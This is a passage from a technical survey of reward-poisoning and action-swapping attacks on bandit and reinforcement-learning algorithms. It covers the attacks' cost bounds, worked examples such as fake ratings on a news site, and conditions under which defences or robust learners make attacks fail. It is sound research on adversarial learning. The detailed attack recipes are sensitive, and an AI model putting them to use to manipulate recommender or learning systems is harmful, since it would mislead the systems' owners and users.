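| Raise B | +0.2 | about 10,000,000 | about 2,000,000 |
| Lower A every time | −0.2 | about 145 | about 29 |
| Lower A once | −1.9 | 1 | about 1.9 |

The attack in the last row uses the UCB formula. After one pull, A's bonus is at most 0.3 × √16.1 = 1.2 during the first ten million rounds. If A's only recorded reward is more than 1.2 below B's average, the algorithm won't pull A again in those rounds. The attacker must also allow for luck in B's early rewards, which brings the total to about 1.9.

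### Managing without the true averages

A real attacker would rarely know the averages in advance. Jun and colleagues' attacker estimates them while the learner is running. The attacker never changes the target's rewards, so the target's recorded average is honest, and the original rewards of the other arms pass through the attacker's hands. A standard inequality limits how far an average of N rewards can stray from the truth:

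β(N) = √((2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average stays within β(N) of its true value in every round. After each pull of another arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's recorded average at least 2β below the target's. The margin is 2β because the target's average may be up to β too high now and up to β too low later. In the example, with δ = 0.05, 2β(1) is 0.62, the margin for luck in the last row of the table.

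Against an ε-greedy learner, this keeps the target's average highest, so the learner pulls other arms only when it explores. If ε shrinks like 1/t, the total change to the rewards is of order log T, about the same as for the oracle attack. The attacker doesn't need to know how fast ε shrinks. In a simulation with two arms whose mean rewards differed by 0.1, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it.

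UCB also takes the exploration bonus into account, so the attacker has to push the other arms down by a further amount, Δ₀. Each of those arms then gets at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T pulls. An attacker who knows T can choose Δ₀ in proportion to σ√(log T), which leaves only a few pulls per arm and reduces the total change to the rewards to the order of Kσ√(log T). An oracle attacker who knows T and knows that the learner runs UCB can achieve the same reduction by choosing the gap this way. The reduction therefore comes from knowing the exploration rule. In Jun and colleagues' simulation of UCB, the learner pulled the target arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 pulls without the attack.

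### The price of a UCB learner

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know when training will end could keep the total change to the rewards to order √(log T). Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed how to do it. Each time the learner returns to an arm, the attacker pushes that arm down further, with a gap that grows exponentially in the number of pulls. The exploration bonus grows only like √(log t), so each attacked arm gets only on the order of log log T pulls, where log log T is 2.8 for ten million rounds. The total change to the rewards is of order Kσ√(log T), ignoring log log factors, plus the sum of the original gaps.

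The final version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, proves that no attacker can do much better. In the last round in which the learner pulls the target, the better arm's total must be lower than the target's. If the learner has pulled the better arm N times by then, the attacker must have lowered its average reward by about Δ + σ√(log T / N), where Δ is the true gap. The combined change to the rewards is N times that amount, which is smallest when N = 1 and is then of order √(log T). The theorem states that, for large enough T, if an attacker changes the rewards by a combined amount less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, the learner pulls the better arm more than T/26 times with probability 0.9. This threshold is negative in the two-article example, so the theorem describes how the required change grows but doesn't give a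 useful minimum for small problems.

Zuo also proved that an attack on ε-greedy must change rewards by a total of at least the order of log T when ε shrinks like 1/t. The learner explores at random whatever its averages are, so the attacker can't stop it from revisiting the better arm and has to falsify the reward each time. In the 2020 version, Zuo suggested that UCB is perhaps easier to exploit than randomised algorithms. But the final version includes an attack on Thompson sampling, which is also randomised, that needs a total change of order √(log T). Thompson sampling draws a random score for each arm from a bell curve centred on the arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest score, so it is extremely unlikely to pull an arm whose average is low enough. Attacking ε-greedy therefore takes a larger total change because its exploration ignores the recorded rewards, not simply because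 it is random.

### When rewards have limits

In the smallest attack on the news site, the attacker records a reward of about −0.93 for an article that normally earns 1.0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this reward is 19 standard deviations from the average, and a site that counts clicks or stars could not record it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that earlier attacks unrealistically let the attacker change real users' feedback in any round by any amount. Their attacker can only add fake records, which can be for any arm but must have valid rewards.

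This attacker waits until UCB has tried a rival arm on the order of log T times, then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings. Once the rival's average is low enough, UCB won't return to it before round T. The closer the target's average is to the lowest possible rating, the larger the batch must be. Lowering a rival's average from 4 stars to 3 takes one fake one-star review for every two genuine reviews, but lowering it to match a target that averages 1.1 stars takes 29 fake reviews for every genuine one. The proof therefore requires a gap between the target's average and the lowest rating. Zeng and colleagues also show that an attacker who can add only small batches at intervals can still succeed with a total number of fakes that grows more slowly than T.

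Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study what happens when that gap disappears. The learner starts from a log of past interactions, and the attacker can add fake records to the log but loses all access once the learner goes live. If the target is at or very near the minimum reward, lowering rivals is no longer enough, and the attacker has to raise the target too. Genuine rewards dilute the fake ones over time, so the attacker needs about ρT/R fake records for the target's average to be ρ above the minimum in the final round, where R is the range of possible rewards. Each rival then needs about 9σ² log T/ρ² records to bring its bonus below ρ. A larger ρ therefore requires more fake records for the target and fewer for its rivals.

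The compromise that needs the fewest fake records puts two thirds of them on the target, and the total grows like T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). For two articles, click rewards of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, the leading term is about 59,000 fake records. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that no attack on UCB that keeps the learner on such a target in every round can use substantially fewer. If the target's average reward is well above the minimum possible reward, the total falls to the order of K log T and the attacker can concentrate on the rivals. Jun and colleagues' advice to lower the rivals' rewards and leave the target's alone therefore depends on that gap.

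### Swapping arms

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker who can't change the rewards but can secretly replace the arm the learner chose with another. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of swaps. An attacker who knew which arm was worst could substitute it whenever the learner chose any arm but the target. Every other arm would then seem as bad as the worst one, and the target would look best.

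Liu and Lai's attacker has to find the worst arm during the attack. It knows which arm produced each reward, so the attack distorts the learner's estimates but not the attacker's. The attacker substitutes the arm with the lowest value of estimated average reward minus a margin for uncertainty. This rule is the reverse of UCB, and it settles on the worst arm for the same reason that UCB normally settles on the best. The learner chooses the target arm in all but O(log T) rounds, and the attacker makes O(log T) substitutions.

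The attack fails if the target is the worst arm, as B is in the two-article example, because showing B in place of A can make A look as bad as B but never worse. Attacks on transitions have the same weakness. Liu and Lai prove that with O(log T) swaps, no attacker can limit the number of times a UCB learner chooses other arms to the order of log T. That number must grow at least as fast as a small power of T, with an exponent below 9/64K. This is a modest restriction, since the learner could still choose the worst arm most of the time.

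They also designed a variant of UCB that resists swaps. Its owner assumes that the attacker will make at most A swaps, and the learner pulls each arm 2A times before it starts to choose among them. It then enlarges each arm's bonus to cover the most damage that A swaps could do. Regret grows no faster than the larger of log T and A, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker makes more than A swaps.

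### Learners that expect an adversary

Some bandit algorithms don't assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. The best known, Exp3, picks arms at random with probabilities that depend on past losses. Its regret over T rounds stays of order √T even if an opponent chose the whole sequence of losses in advance.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that an attack can succeed even if the attacker knows only the learner's regret rate, T^α, and must keep every loss between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker reports the maximum loss of 1. If the target's own loss always stays at least ρ below 1, the regret guarantee limits both the number of times the learner pulls another arm and the total change to the losses to the order of T^α/ρ, by the same reasoning as in Rakhsha and colleagues' theorem. Attacking a learner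 with a lower regret rate therefore requires less change. If the target's true loss can reach 1, the attacker also has to reduce it by a small amount that shrinks over time, and the total change rises to the order of T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3.

In a million rounds with losses of 0.5 for the target arm and 0 for the other, Exp3 chose the target 98.5% of the time under attack and 1.5% without the attack. The attacker changed the losses by a total of 14,500. Ma and Zhou also tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that allows for a set amount of corruption. It chose the target 63.2% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the amount allowed for.

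They also prove that any attacker that succeeds against every learner with regret rate T^α must, for some of those learners, change the feedback by a total of at least order T^α. For α = ½, this total is √T, which grows far faster than the √(log T) that suffices against a known UCB learner with unrestricted rewards. The comparison is only rough because the two settings differ in more than the attacker's knowledge.

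### How small a change can redirect Q-learning

An attacker faces an extra problem in an MDP because a Q-learner can only learn about a state by going there, whereas a bandit learner can pull any arm at any time. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the whole environment and the learner's algorithm, and sees the learner's table of Q-values at every step. The attacker may add any amount between −Δ and Δ to each reward. The target policy can cover only some states, called target states. Zhang and colleagues judge an attack by the number of steps on which the Q-table disagrees with the target policy, so a faster attack is better, however much it changes the rewards.

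Their example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 0.1, reaching the goal earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to go left in the leftmost state, where it will bump into the wall forever, and to go right everywhere else. Without an attack, going right from the leftmost state is worth 0.385 and going left 0.247, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.1385.

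By the inequality behind Huang and Zhu's robust region, such an attacker can shift the learned Q-values by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so two of them can approach each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Huang and Zhu assumed that the false cost of each action never changes, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit also holds when the attacker adjusts the rewards as the learner learns. This gives two thresholds below which an attack must fail:

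| Limit on each change | Consequence | Value in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state | The learner settles on the optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| Below (1 − γ)/2 × the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best action | The attacker can't keep the target policy in place | 0.0069 |
| Above (1 + γ)/2 × the same shortfall | A non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.132 |
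| Large enough for the Fast Adaptive Attack to make every change in full | The Fast Adaptive Attack succeeds | 1, found by simulation |

The two lowest thresholds are equal here because the state the attacker cares about also has the smallest gap. In general, the second can be higher than the first, and between the two the attacker may be able to disturb the learner's policy but not install the target.

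The proof of the 0.132 threshold uses an attack that ignores the Q-table. The attacker raises the optimal Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers those of the other actions in the target states by the same amount, and uses the map between rewards and Q-values to find the rewards that produce these values. No reward changes by more than Δ. This threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 19 times the one below which attacks must fail. For limits between the two thresholds, the theorems don't determine whether an attack will succeed.

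### Steering the learner to the right place

The non-adaptive attack is guaranteed to work, but it may take a very long time. In the chain, the learner soon learns that moving right is the better action in almost every state, so it reaches the leftmost state only by making several random left moves in a row. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, it makes such a move one time in twenty, and each additional state multiplies the expected number of steps to get there by about 19. In general, the time an ε-greedy learner needs to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues' bound on how long their non-adaptive attack takes grows with that time.

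Their Fast Adaptive Attack gets around this by temporarily teaching the learner a route to one target state at a time, beginning with the states farthest from the start. The attacker rewards moves towards the chosen state, teaches the learner the target action when it arrives, then turns to the next target state and leaves the finished one alone. In the chain, the attacker first lures the learner to the left end and teaches it to stay against the wall, then works back towards the goal. If the attacker began by teaching "go right" in the second state from the left, the learner would turn back there instead of reaching the leftmost state.

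At each step, the attacker uses the learner's update rule to calculate the reward that will rank the latest action first or last. Q-learning moves a Q-value only a fraction α of the way towards its new estimate, so raising a value by x requires an extra reward of x/α. This is about 1.1x at α = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, but 100x at α = 0.01.

If the attacker can make changes of that size, the expected number of off-target steps is at most

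k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + (|A|/(1 − ε)) · (|A|/ε)^k · D,

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and D is the longest expected journey between two states for a learner that takes the best route but sometimes explores. In grid worlds whose episodes are not too long, this is polynomial in the number of states, provided that k grows no faster than log |S|. The bound is exponential in k, because the actions already taught may point away from the next target state, in which case the learner can get past them only by exploring. With four target states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor (|A|/ε)^k is already 160,000.

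In practice the attack was much faster. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on the five-state chain 1,000 times, for 100,000 steps per run. The non-adaptive attack, with a limit of 0.2 on each change, left the learner off target for an estimated 9,430 steps. The adaptive attack took 30.4 steps, but its limit was 1, which equals the whole reward for reaching the goal. Part of the difference therefore comes from the larger limit and not from adapting to the Q-table.

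Other tests in the paper separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues used a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm to search for better attacks of both kinds. Raising the limit helped the non-adaptive attacks only slightly, while at a limit of 1 the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. They also gave every attack the same limit of 2 and varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states. As the chain got longer, the time taken by the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially, while the time taken by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. They write that non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps, but their theorem gives only an exponential upper bound, so the evidence that these attacks are that slow comes from the experiments.

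Both kinds of attack also succeeded below the thresholds of 0.132 and 1, which are sufficient but not necessary for success. The experiments used a constant learning rate, whereas the theorems on the lower three thresholds assume one that shrinks over time. This difference matters little in the chain, where the same action always has the same result, but in a noisy environment a learner with a constant rate would never fully converge.

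### What the attacker has to know and see

An attacker who assumes the wrong algorithm loses this advantage. Suppose the news site runs ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate of 0.1, and the attacker, expecting UCB, lowers article A once to −0.93 and leaves. The site still shows A about once every 20 rounds and receives unaltered rewards. After 19 of these, or roughly 380 rounds, A's average is back above B's. The oracle attack would still work, because it only requires the learner to prefer the arm that appears to give the highest reward, but the attacker would have to stay and falsify A's reward every time the site showed it.

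An adaptive attacker also needs to track the learner's internal state, but can sometimes do so without breaking into the learner. A UCB learner's totals depend only on the arms it has pulled and the rewards it has received, so an attacker who sees both can calculate them. Jun and colleagues point out that large recommendation systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update their policies in separate modules, and that someone who tampers with the data between modules would see both the arms and the rewards. An attacker can also calculate a Q-table after watching every step since training began, if the starting values, learning rate and discount factor are known.

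Neural networks are harder to track. A deep Q-network trains on random samples from its memory, so an observer can't reconstruct its internal state from the rewards alone. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, they froze every layer but the last to make the state small enough for their attacker to use. Their adaptive attack ruined the network's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward.

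## Proofs for attackers who must first learn the environment

To change rewards as little as possible, an attacker has to know how much the learner would gain by departing from the target policy. That gain depends on the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. An attacker who knows neither can still succeed, but has to make larger changes.

Suppose again that the target policy is for the robot to stay in the hall and leave the dock. An attacker who knows the environment can report −1 for each departure from this policy, which changes the reward by 2 at the dock and by 1 in the hall. Another attacker knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that γ is 0.9. This attacker must allow for the possibility that the target policy yields no reward, while a single departure leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. To ensure that departing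 looks worse by at least 1, the attacker must report −10, which changes the reward by 11 at the dock and by 10 in the hall.

An attacker who can only swap actions doesn't have this option. The most harm it can do is substitute the worst action available, so it has to find out which action that is.

The attacker usually starts by making the learner explore, and uses the resulting data to work out which environments are still plausible. The attacker then chooses a change that makes the target policy best in all of them. More data leaves fewer plausible environments, so a smaller change is enough.

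### Coin flips in place of rewards

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack of this kind, called U2, in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). L learners take turns in the same environment for T steps each, like virtual assistants that each adapt to a different user. Each learner starts from scratch, and its actions don't affect what the others experience, so U2 is an attack on a single learner repeated many times, with only the attacker carrying information from one learner to the next.

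The attacker sees every state, action and reward and can change the rewards by any amount. During the exploration stage, the attacker replaces each reward with either 1 or 0, chosen at random with equal probability.

Every policy then earns the same on average, but the learner can't establish this without trying everything. If it has hardly ever tried leaving the dock, its experience would be almost as likely in two other environments. In one, leaving earns slightly more than the coin flip, so every near-optimal policy leaves. In the other, leaving earns slightly less, so no near-optimal policy does. The learner therefore has a substantial chance of choosing a policy that isn't near-optimal in at least one of these environments. To find near-optimal policies reliably, it must try leaving more often.

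The proof assumes that within T steps, with probability at least 1 − β, the learner finds a policy whose value is within α of the best. Such a learner tries a given action in a given state at least a number of times proportional to g²/α², where g is the smallest share of time that any policy choosing that action spends in that state. Halving α quadruples this minimum, so a more accurate learner collects more data for the attacker. The minimum can still be small. With g = 0.1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, it is only five tries, guaranteed with probability one half.

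The learner must also be accurate to a degree that depends on the environment. With ten states and five actions, β must be below 1/400, and α must be below about a third of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state.

### Winning in every plausible environment

After each learner finishes, the attacker estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state. The margins of error shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Once the attack stage begins, the attacker subtracts the following amount from the reward of each wrong action a in state s, or nothing if the result is negative:

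Q_high(s,a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low.

Q_high is the highest value that any plausible environment gives to taking action a once and then following the target policy. V_low is the lowest plausible value of following the target policy throughout, and μ_low is the lowest plausible share of time that the policy's neighbour spends in state s. An attacker who knew the environment would use the true quantities in the same formula. U2 explores until each subtraction is certain to be within a chosen amount m of what that attacker would subtract.

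Rakhsha and colleagues measure the cost as the average change in reward per step, plus a penalty λ for each step off target. With probability at least 1 − 4p, it is at most

(k₀/L) × (max|R| + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ) + (max Δ* + m + λ) × N_off/T.

Here k₀ is an upper limit on the number of learners used for exploration, σ measures the noise in the rewards, Δ* is the change an attacker who knew the environment would make, and N_off is the most steps a learner in the attack stage can spend off target. Since k₀ grows only like log L, the contribution of exploration becomes negligible with enough learners. The rest shrinks as T grows, because N_off grows more slowly than T. By the same reasoning, the share of steps off target is at most k₀/L + N_off/T, even if the exploring learners never follow the target policy.

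The paper contains no experiments, and its formulas can require an enormous amount of data. One example is an environment with two states and two actions, where rewards span a range of 1, σ = 1, m = 0.1, p = 0.05 and there are a thousand learners. U2 can't stop exploring until it has observed the least-tried action at least 1.5 billion times if γ = 0.9, or about 1.4 million times if γ = 0.5.

The exploration stage would also be easy to notice, because the rewards would not depend on what the learners did. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead watch learners behaving normally. However, a good learner soon stops trying actions that turn out badly, so the attacker would see few observations of them, and U2's precision depends on the action with the fewest observations.

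### Skipping the transition probabilities

An attacker who can change rewards without limit doesn't have to learn the transitions. In an attack by Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, there is only one learner, which trains in episodes of H steps. The attacker knows that every average reward lies between −M and M, and narrows this range by watching the rewards. When the learner departs from the target policy at step h, the attacker reports

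lowest plausible reward for the target action − ε − (H − h) × (highest plausible reward − lowest plausible reward).

The last term covers the case where the departure leads to the best rewards for the rest of the episode while the target policy leads to the worst. It serves the same purpose as the −10 in the robot example.

If the learner's regret over T episodes grows like √T, the total change to the rewards also grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. An attacker that learned nothing and used −M and M throughout would achieve the same rate. Each departure would require a larger change, but the number of departures would still grow like √T.

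Rangi and colleagues calculate that U2's total change over L learners is of order T log L + L√T, where the T log L term comes from exploration. They note that repeating their own attack on each learner would need only L√T. Ignoring constants, if each learner trains for a million steps, exploration accounts for most of U2's total unless there are more than about 9,000 learners. U2's advantage is that it can make smaller changes once it has learned the environment.

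Neither method is guaranteed to work if false rewards must stay within fixed limits. For that case, Rangi and colleagues combine false rewards with swapped actions, which again requires no knowledge of the environment.

### Substituting the worst action

In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Liu and Lai extended their work on bandits to MDPs. The learner trains for K episodes of H steps each, or T = KH steps in total, and the attacker can only replace the learner's actions with others.

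In one simple attack, the attacker executes the optimal action whenever the learner chooses the target action, and vice versa. The target action then appears to earn the optimal reward, so the learner adopts the target policy. However, the attacker has to swap actions at almost every step, and the learner still earns as much as before.

Liu and Lai's main attack leaves the target action alone and replaces every other action with the worst one, meaning the action with the lowest value if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The learner comes to prefer the target policy, as can be shown by working backwards from the last step of an episode. Only the immediate reward matters at that step, and every wrong action now earns the worst action's reward, which is lower than the target action's, so the target action is best. At the step before, the learner's best plan for the last step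 is therefore the target policy. Each wrong action is then worth only as much as the worst action followed by the target policy, so the target action is best here too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

Let Δ_min be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the value of the target action and the value of the worst action. Each departure from the target policy costs the learner at least Δ_min in the environment it experiences, so

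expected number of swaps ≤ expected number of departures ≤ regret/Δ_min.

A learner with a regret of 1,000 and a Δ_min of 0.1 would depart from the target policy at most 10,000 times on average. The theorem requires Δ_min to be positive, so in every state, at every step, some action must be worse than the target action. The robot's target policy does not meet this condition, because the only alternative to leaving the dock earns more.

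### Finding the worst action

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate the value of taking each action and then following the target policy. But the learner doesn't follow the target policy at first, and if the attacker kept substituting bad actions, few episodes would show what happens under that policy.

Liu and Lai solve this with a random choice. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker executes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. With probability 1/H, it instead tries the action that could plausibly be the worst, the one with the lowest estimated value minus a margin of error, as in their bandit attack. When estimating values, the attacker gives extra weight to episodes that stayed on target, to compensate for those that did not. The weight increases by a factor of H/(H − 1) at each corrected step, so it never exceeds e (about 2.72) over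 an episode, which keeps the estimates from becoming too noisy.

Not knowing the environment makes the attack more expensive in two ways. A wrong action now leads to a bad result only once in H times, so it looks only slightly worse than the target action and the learner takes longer to abandon it. The attacker also makes some swaps just to find the worst action. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the number of swaps is at most

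H(ℛ + 2H²√(ℛ log(1/p)))/Δ_min + 307SAH⁴ log(2SAT/p)/Δ_min²,

where ℛ is a limit on the learner's regret and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The theorem also requires a stronger condition on the learner, low dynamic regret, which means low regret compared with the best policy for each episode. This condition is needed because the substituted actions change as the attacker's estimates improve, so the learner faces a changing environment. Liu and Lai prove without this assumption that the number of swaps grows only like log T for UCB-H, a Q-learning algorithm that explores like a UCB bandit learner. That bound includes the tenth power of H.

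The attack was tested on UCB-H and two related algorithms, in a ring of ten states with five actions. Each learner trained for a billion episodes of ten steps. The number of swaps grew roughly like log T and nearly matched the number made by an attacker who knew the environment. However, the informed attacker also substituted the worst action only once in H times, although substituting it every time would have been more effective. The comparison therefore understates how much an attacker loses by not knowing the environment.

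These simulations are also better evidence of the attack's practical cost than the general bound is. The average rewards in the ring ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ_min was at most 0.6. That makes the last term of the bound more than 12 billion, but the learner took only 10 billion steps.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target action, and searches for the worst action by repeatedly dividing the range of actions in two. The number of swaps needed for this search grows like K raised to a power below 1, multiplied by a logarithm, which is slower than K but faster than the logarithmic growth for a finite list of actions. The proof again assumes low dynamic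 regret.

### Attacks without a proof

Li and colleagues object that it is hard to decide when an attacker should stop exploring and start attacking. Their attacker does both at once, adjusting the false rewards and transitions after each batch of the learner's experience. It chooses false Q-values and calculates the false rewards from them. This avoids the natural alternative of penalising violations of the Bellman equation, which would require two independent next states for the same state and action, when the attacker sees only one.

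They have not proved that the method converges. In five runs against a Q-learner in a maze, the learner's Q-values settled close to the attacker's, with the intended margin of 1. But the simulation supplied a fresh result for every action in every state at each iteration, so the attacker never had to get the learner to explore. The attacker also raised the reward for the target action at the decisive junction, so it altered rewards when the learner obeyed as well as when it did not.

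*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) studies an attacker who changes physical conditions, such as the height of the terrain or the strength of the wind. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learner, and it chooses each change using a neural network's summary of the victim's recent states and actions. Its objective balances how closely the victim's behaviour resembles the target behaviour against how much the conditions have changed.

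In a grid world with hills, this attack worked about as well as one by an attacker who knew the environment, but took about 20% longer to train. In a simulated moon landing, an attacker changed the wind to train neural-network learners to hover near a flag instead of landing, and they still hovered there after the wind returned to normal. The evidence for these attacks is experimental, as it is for other attacks on neural networks by attackers who don't know the environment.

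The attacker in these tests lacked a model of the environment but could practise in it. Xu and colleagues trained it on a substitute learner, restoring the original conditions before each new attempt. Training took 300 to 800 attack episodes, depending on how heavily they penalised changes to the terrain. The attacker also needed examples of the target behaviour in the unaltered environment.

### What the attackers still need

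| Attack | Knowledge or access still needed | Learner | Price of not knowing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, rewards | States, actions, discount factor, starting distribution, noise level, many successive learners | Reliably finds near-optimal policies and makes few mistakes | A number of learners of order log L used for exploration |
| Rangi and colleagues, rewards | States, actions, range of average rewards, noise level, length of episodes and of training | Regret of order √T | Larger changes to each reward |
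| Liu and Lai, actions | States, actions, length of episodes and of training, a target that is nowhere the worst choice | Low dynamic regret, or UCB-H | Regret term multiplied by H, plus a term of order log T |
| Li and colleagues, rewards and transitions | Which states can follow each action | Q-learning in the test | No proven limit |
| Xu and colleagues, physical conditions | Practice in the environment, examples of the target behaviour | Several algorithms in tests | About 20% more training time in one test |

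All these attackers can also see every state the learner visits and every action it takes. Rakhsha and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a seller who uses fake purchases and reviews to promote a product on a shopping site, without knowing the market or the ranking algorithm. Such a seller would not see the ranking system's state at each step and could falsify only some of the feedback, so the guarantee for U2 would not apply.

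## Proofs of when an attack must fail or cost too much

An attacker who must keep false rewards within fixed limits, such as those of a star rating, may be unable to teach an agent some policies, even with complete knowledge of the environment.

### An attack that runs out of room

Rangi and colleagues prove this with an environment of two states and two actions, which can again be the robot's hall and dock. Each episode lasts two steps, and every reward, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1. The average rewards are:

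| Room | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dock | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the robot to stay wherever it is, and can change the reward only when it moves. A robot that starts in the hall and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead moves to the dock and then stays there, the attacker can lower the reward for moving from 1 to 0, but can't change the 0.6 for staying at the dock, because staying is the target action. Moving to the dock therefore earns at least 0.6 in total, which is more than 0.5, so the target policy can't be optimal. If rewards could be negative, the attacker could report −0.2 for moving, which would lower that total to 0.4.

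Swapping actions doesn't work either. The attacker can only replace moving with staying, so a robot that tries to move gets the same 0.5 as one that chooses to stay, and the swap doesn't steer a learner toward the target policy.

This example depends on the rule against changing the rewards for target actions, which normally limits how much tampering an attack needs. If every episode starts in the hall, a robot that obeys the attacker never sees the dock. An attacker who could report 0.3 for staying at the dock and 0 for every move would make staying the best action in both rooms, and would rarely have to falsify a reward. The robot in this example is therefore safe only if episodes often start at the dock, or if something else prevents the attacker from falsifying rewards there.

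### Combining the two kinds of tampering

An attacker who can both swap actions and falsify rewards can succeed within the same limits. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. A robot that tries to leave the hall stays where it is and receives 0, then earns 0.25 if it chooses to stay at the next step. Its total is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for following the target policy at both steps.

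The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or the transitions. Because of the swap, a wrong action leads to the same next states as the target action, so the two differ only in their immediate reward. Each wrong action adds at least μ_min to the learner's regret, where μ_min is the smallest average reward of any target action (0.25 in the example), so the learner takes at most regret/μ_min wrong actions. If regret grows like √T over T episodes, so do the number of swaps and the total change to the rewards.

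Rangi and colleagues assume that every average reward is above 0, which they say avoids minor technicalities about ties. The attack also depends on this assumption. If a target action earns nothing, as in the original version of the robot example, reporting a reward of 0 for the alternatives can't make them look worse than the target. The limit on departures also grows without bound as μ_min approaches 0.

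They show that no attack can succeed against every learner of this kind with total changes that grow more slowly than √T. Their evidence is BARBAR-RL, an algorithm whose regret stays within the order of √T + C² when an attacker who sees its actions makes changes totalling C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, so the learner's average shortfall still goes to zero and it can't be following an inferior target policy most of the time. Attacks on less robust learners may need much smaller changes, as attacks on UCB do among bandit algorithms.

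If false rewards are unbounded, an attacker can succeed by falsifying rewards alone, and Rangi and colleagues' attack from the previous section also has a cost of order √T.

### When actions share features

So far, the attacker could lower one action's reward without affecting the learner's estimates for any other, because the learner used a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. Learners in larger environments have to generalise, which can make an attack harder.

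The standard theoretical model of such an environment is the linear MDP. Each action in each state has a list of d numbers, its features, written φ(s,a). The average reward at step h is φ(s,a)·θ_h, the sum of the features weighted by θ_h. The probability of reaching each next state is also linear in the features, because the next-state distribution is a mixture of d fixed distributions with the features as the proportions. The Q-values are therefore linear too, with their own weights w_h. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network. A table is the special case in which every state–action pair has its own feature.

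Suppose a learner chooses between a half dose and a full dose of a drug, and assumes that the benefit is proportional to the dose. The half dose earns a reward of 0.4 and the full dose 0.8. An attacker who wants the learner to prefer the half dose can falsely report terrible results for the full dose. But each time the learner chooses the half dose, it sees a true reward of 0.4, which implies 0.8 for the full dose. Eventually these true rewards outweigh the false ones. To prevent this, the attacker would have to falsify the half dose's reward as well, at every step.

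The protection disappears if the learner also fits a constant, even though the drug is the same. The learner could then estimate the benefit as 0.6 − 0.4 × dose, which gives the correct 0.4 for the half dose but only 0.2 for the full dose.

### A test for whether an attack can work

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues turned this idea into a general test in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. They call an environment attackable for a target policy π† if, against any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To decide whether this is possible, the attacker looks for false reward weights θ†_h that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

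- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s,a) + ε for every other action a, where Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards.
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h.
- The length of θ†_h is at most √d.

The inequality on Q-values makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. The equation leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker alters rewards only when the learner takes a different action. The limit on length, which also applies to real rewards in a linear MDP, stops the attacker from using arbitrarily large false rewards.

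The inequality and the equation apply only to states that the target policy visits. In other states, the attacker may change the reward for any action, including the target action. The Q-values of a fixed target policy are linear in the reward weights, so the attack problem is again a convex program.

Let ε* be the largest margin that meets the conditions. If ε* is positive, the attacker reports the false reward whenever the learner strays, and regret/ε* bounds the number of times this happens, as in earlier proofs. If ε* is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust. In the drug example, ε* is −0.4 for the learner without a constant and at least 0.2 for the learner with one.

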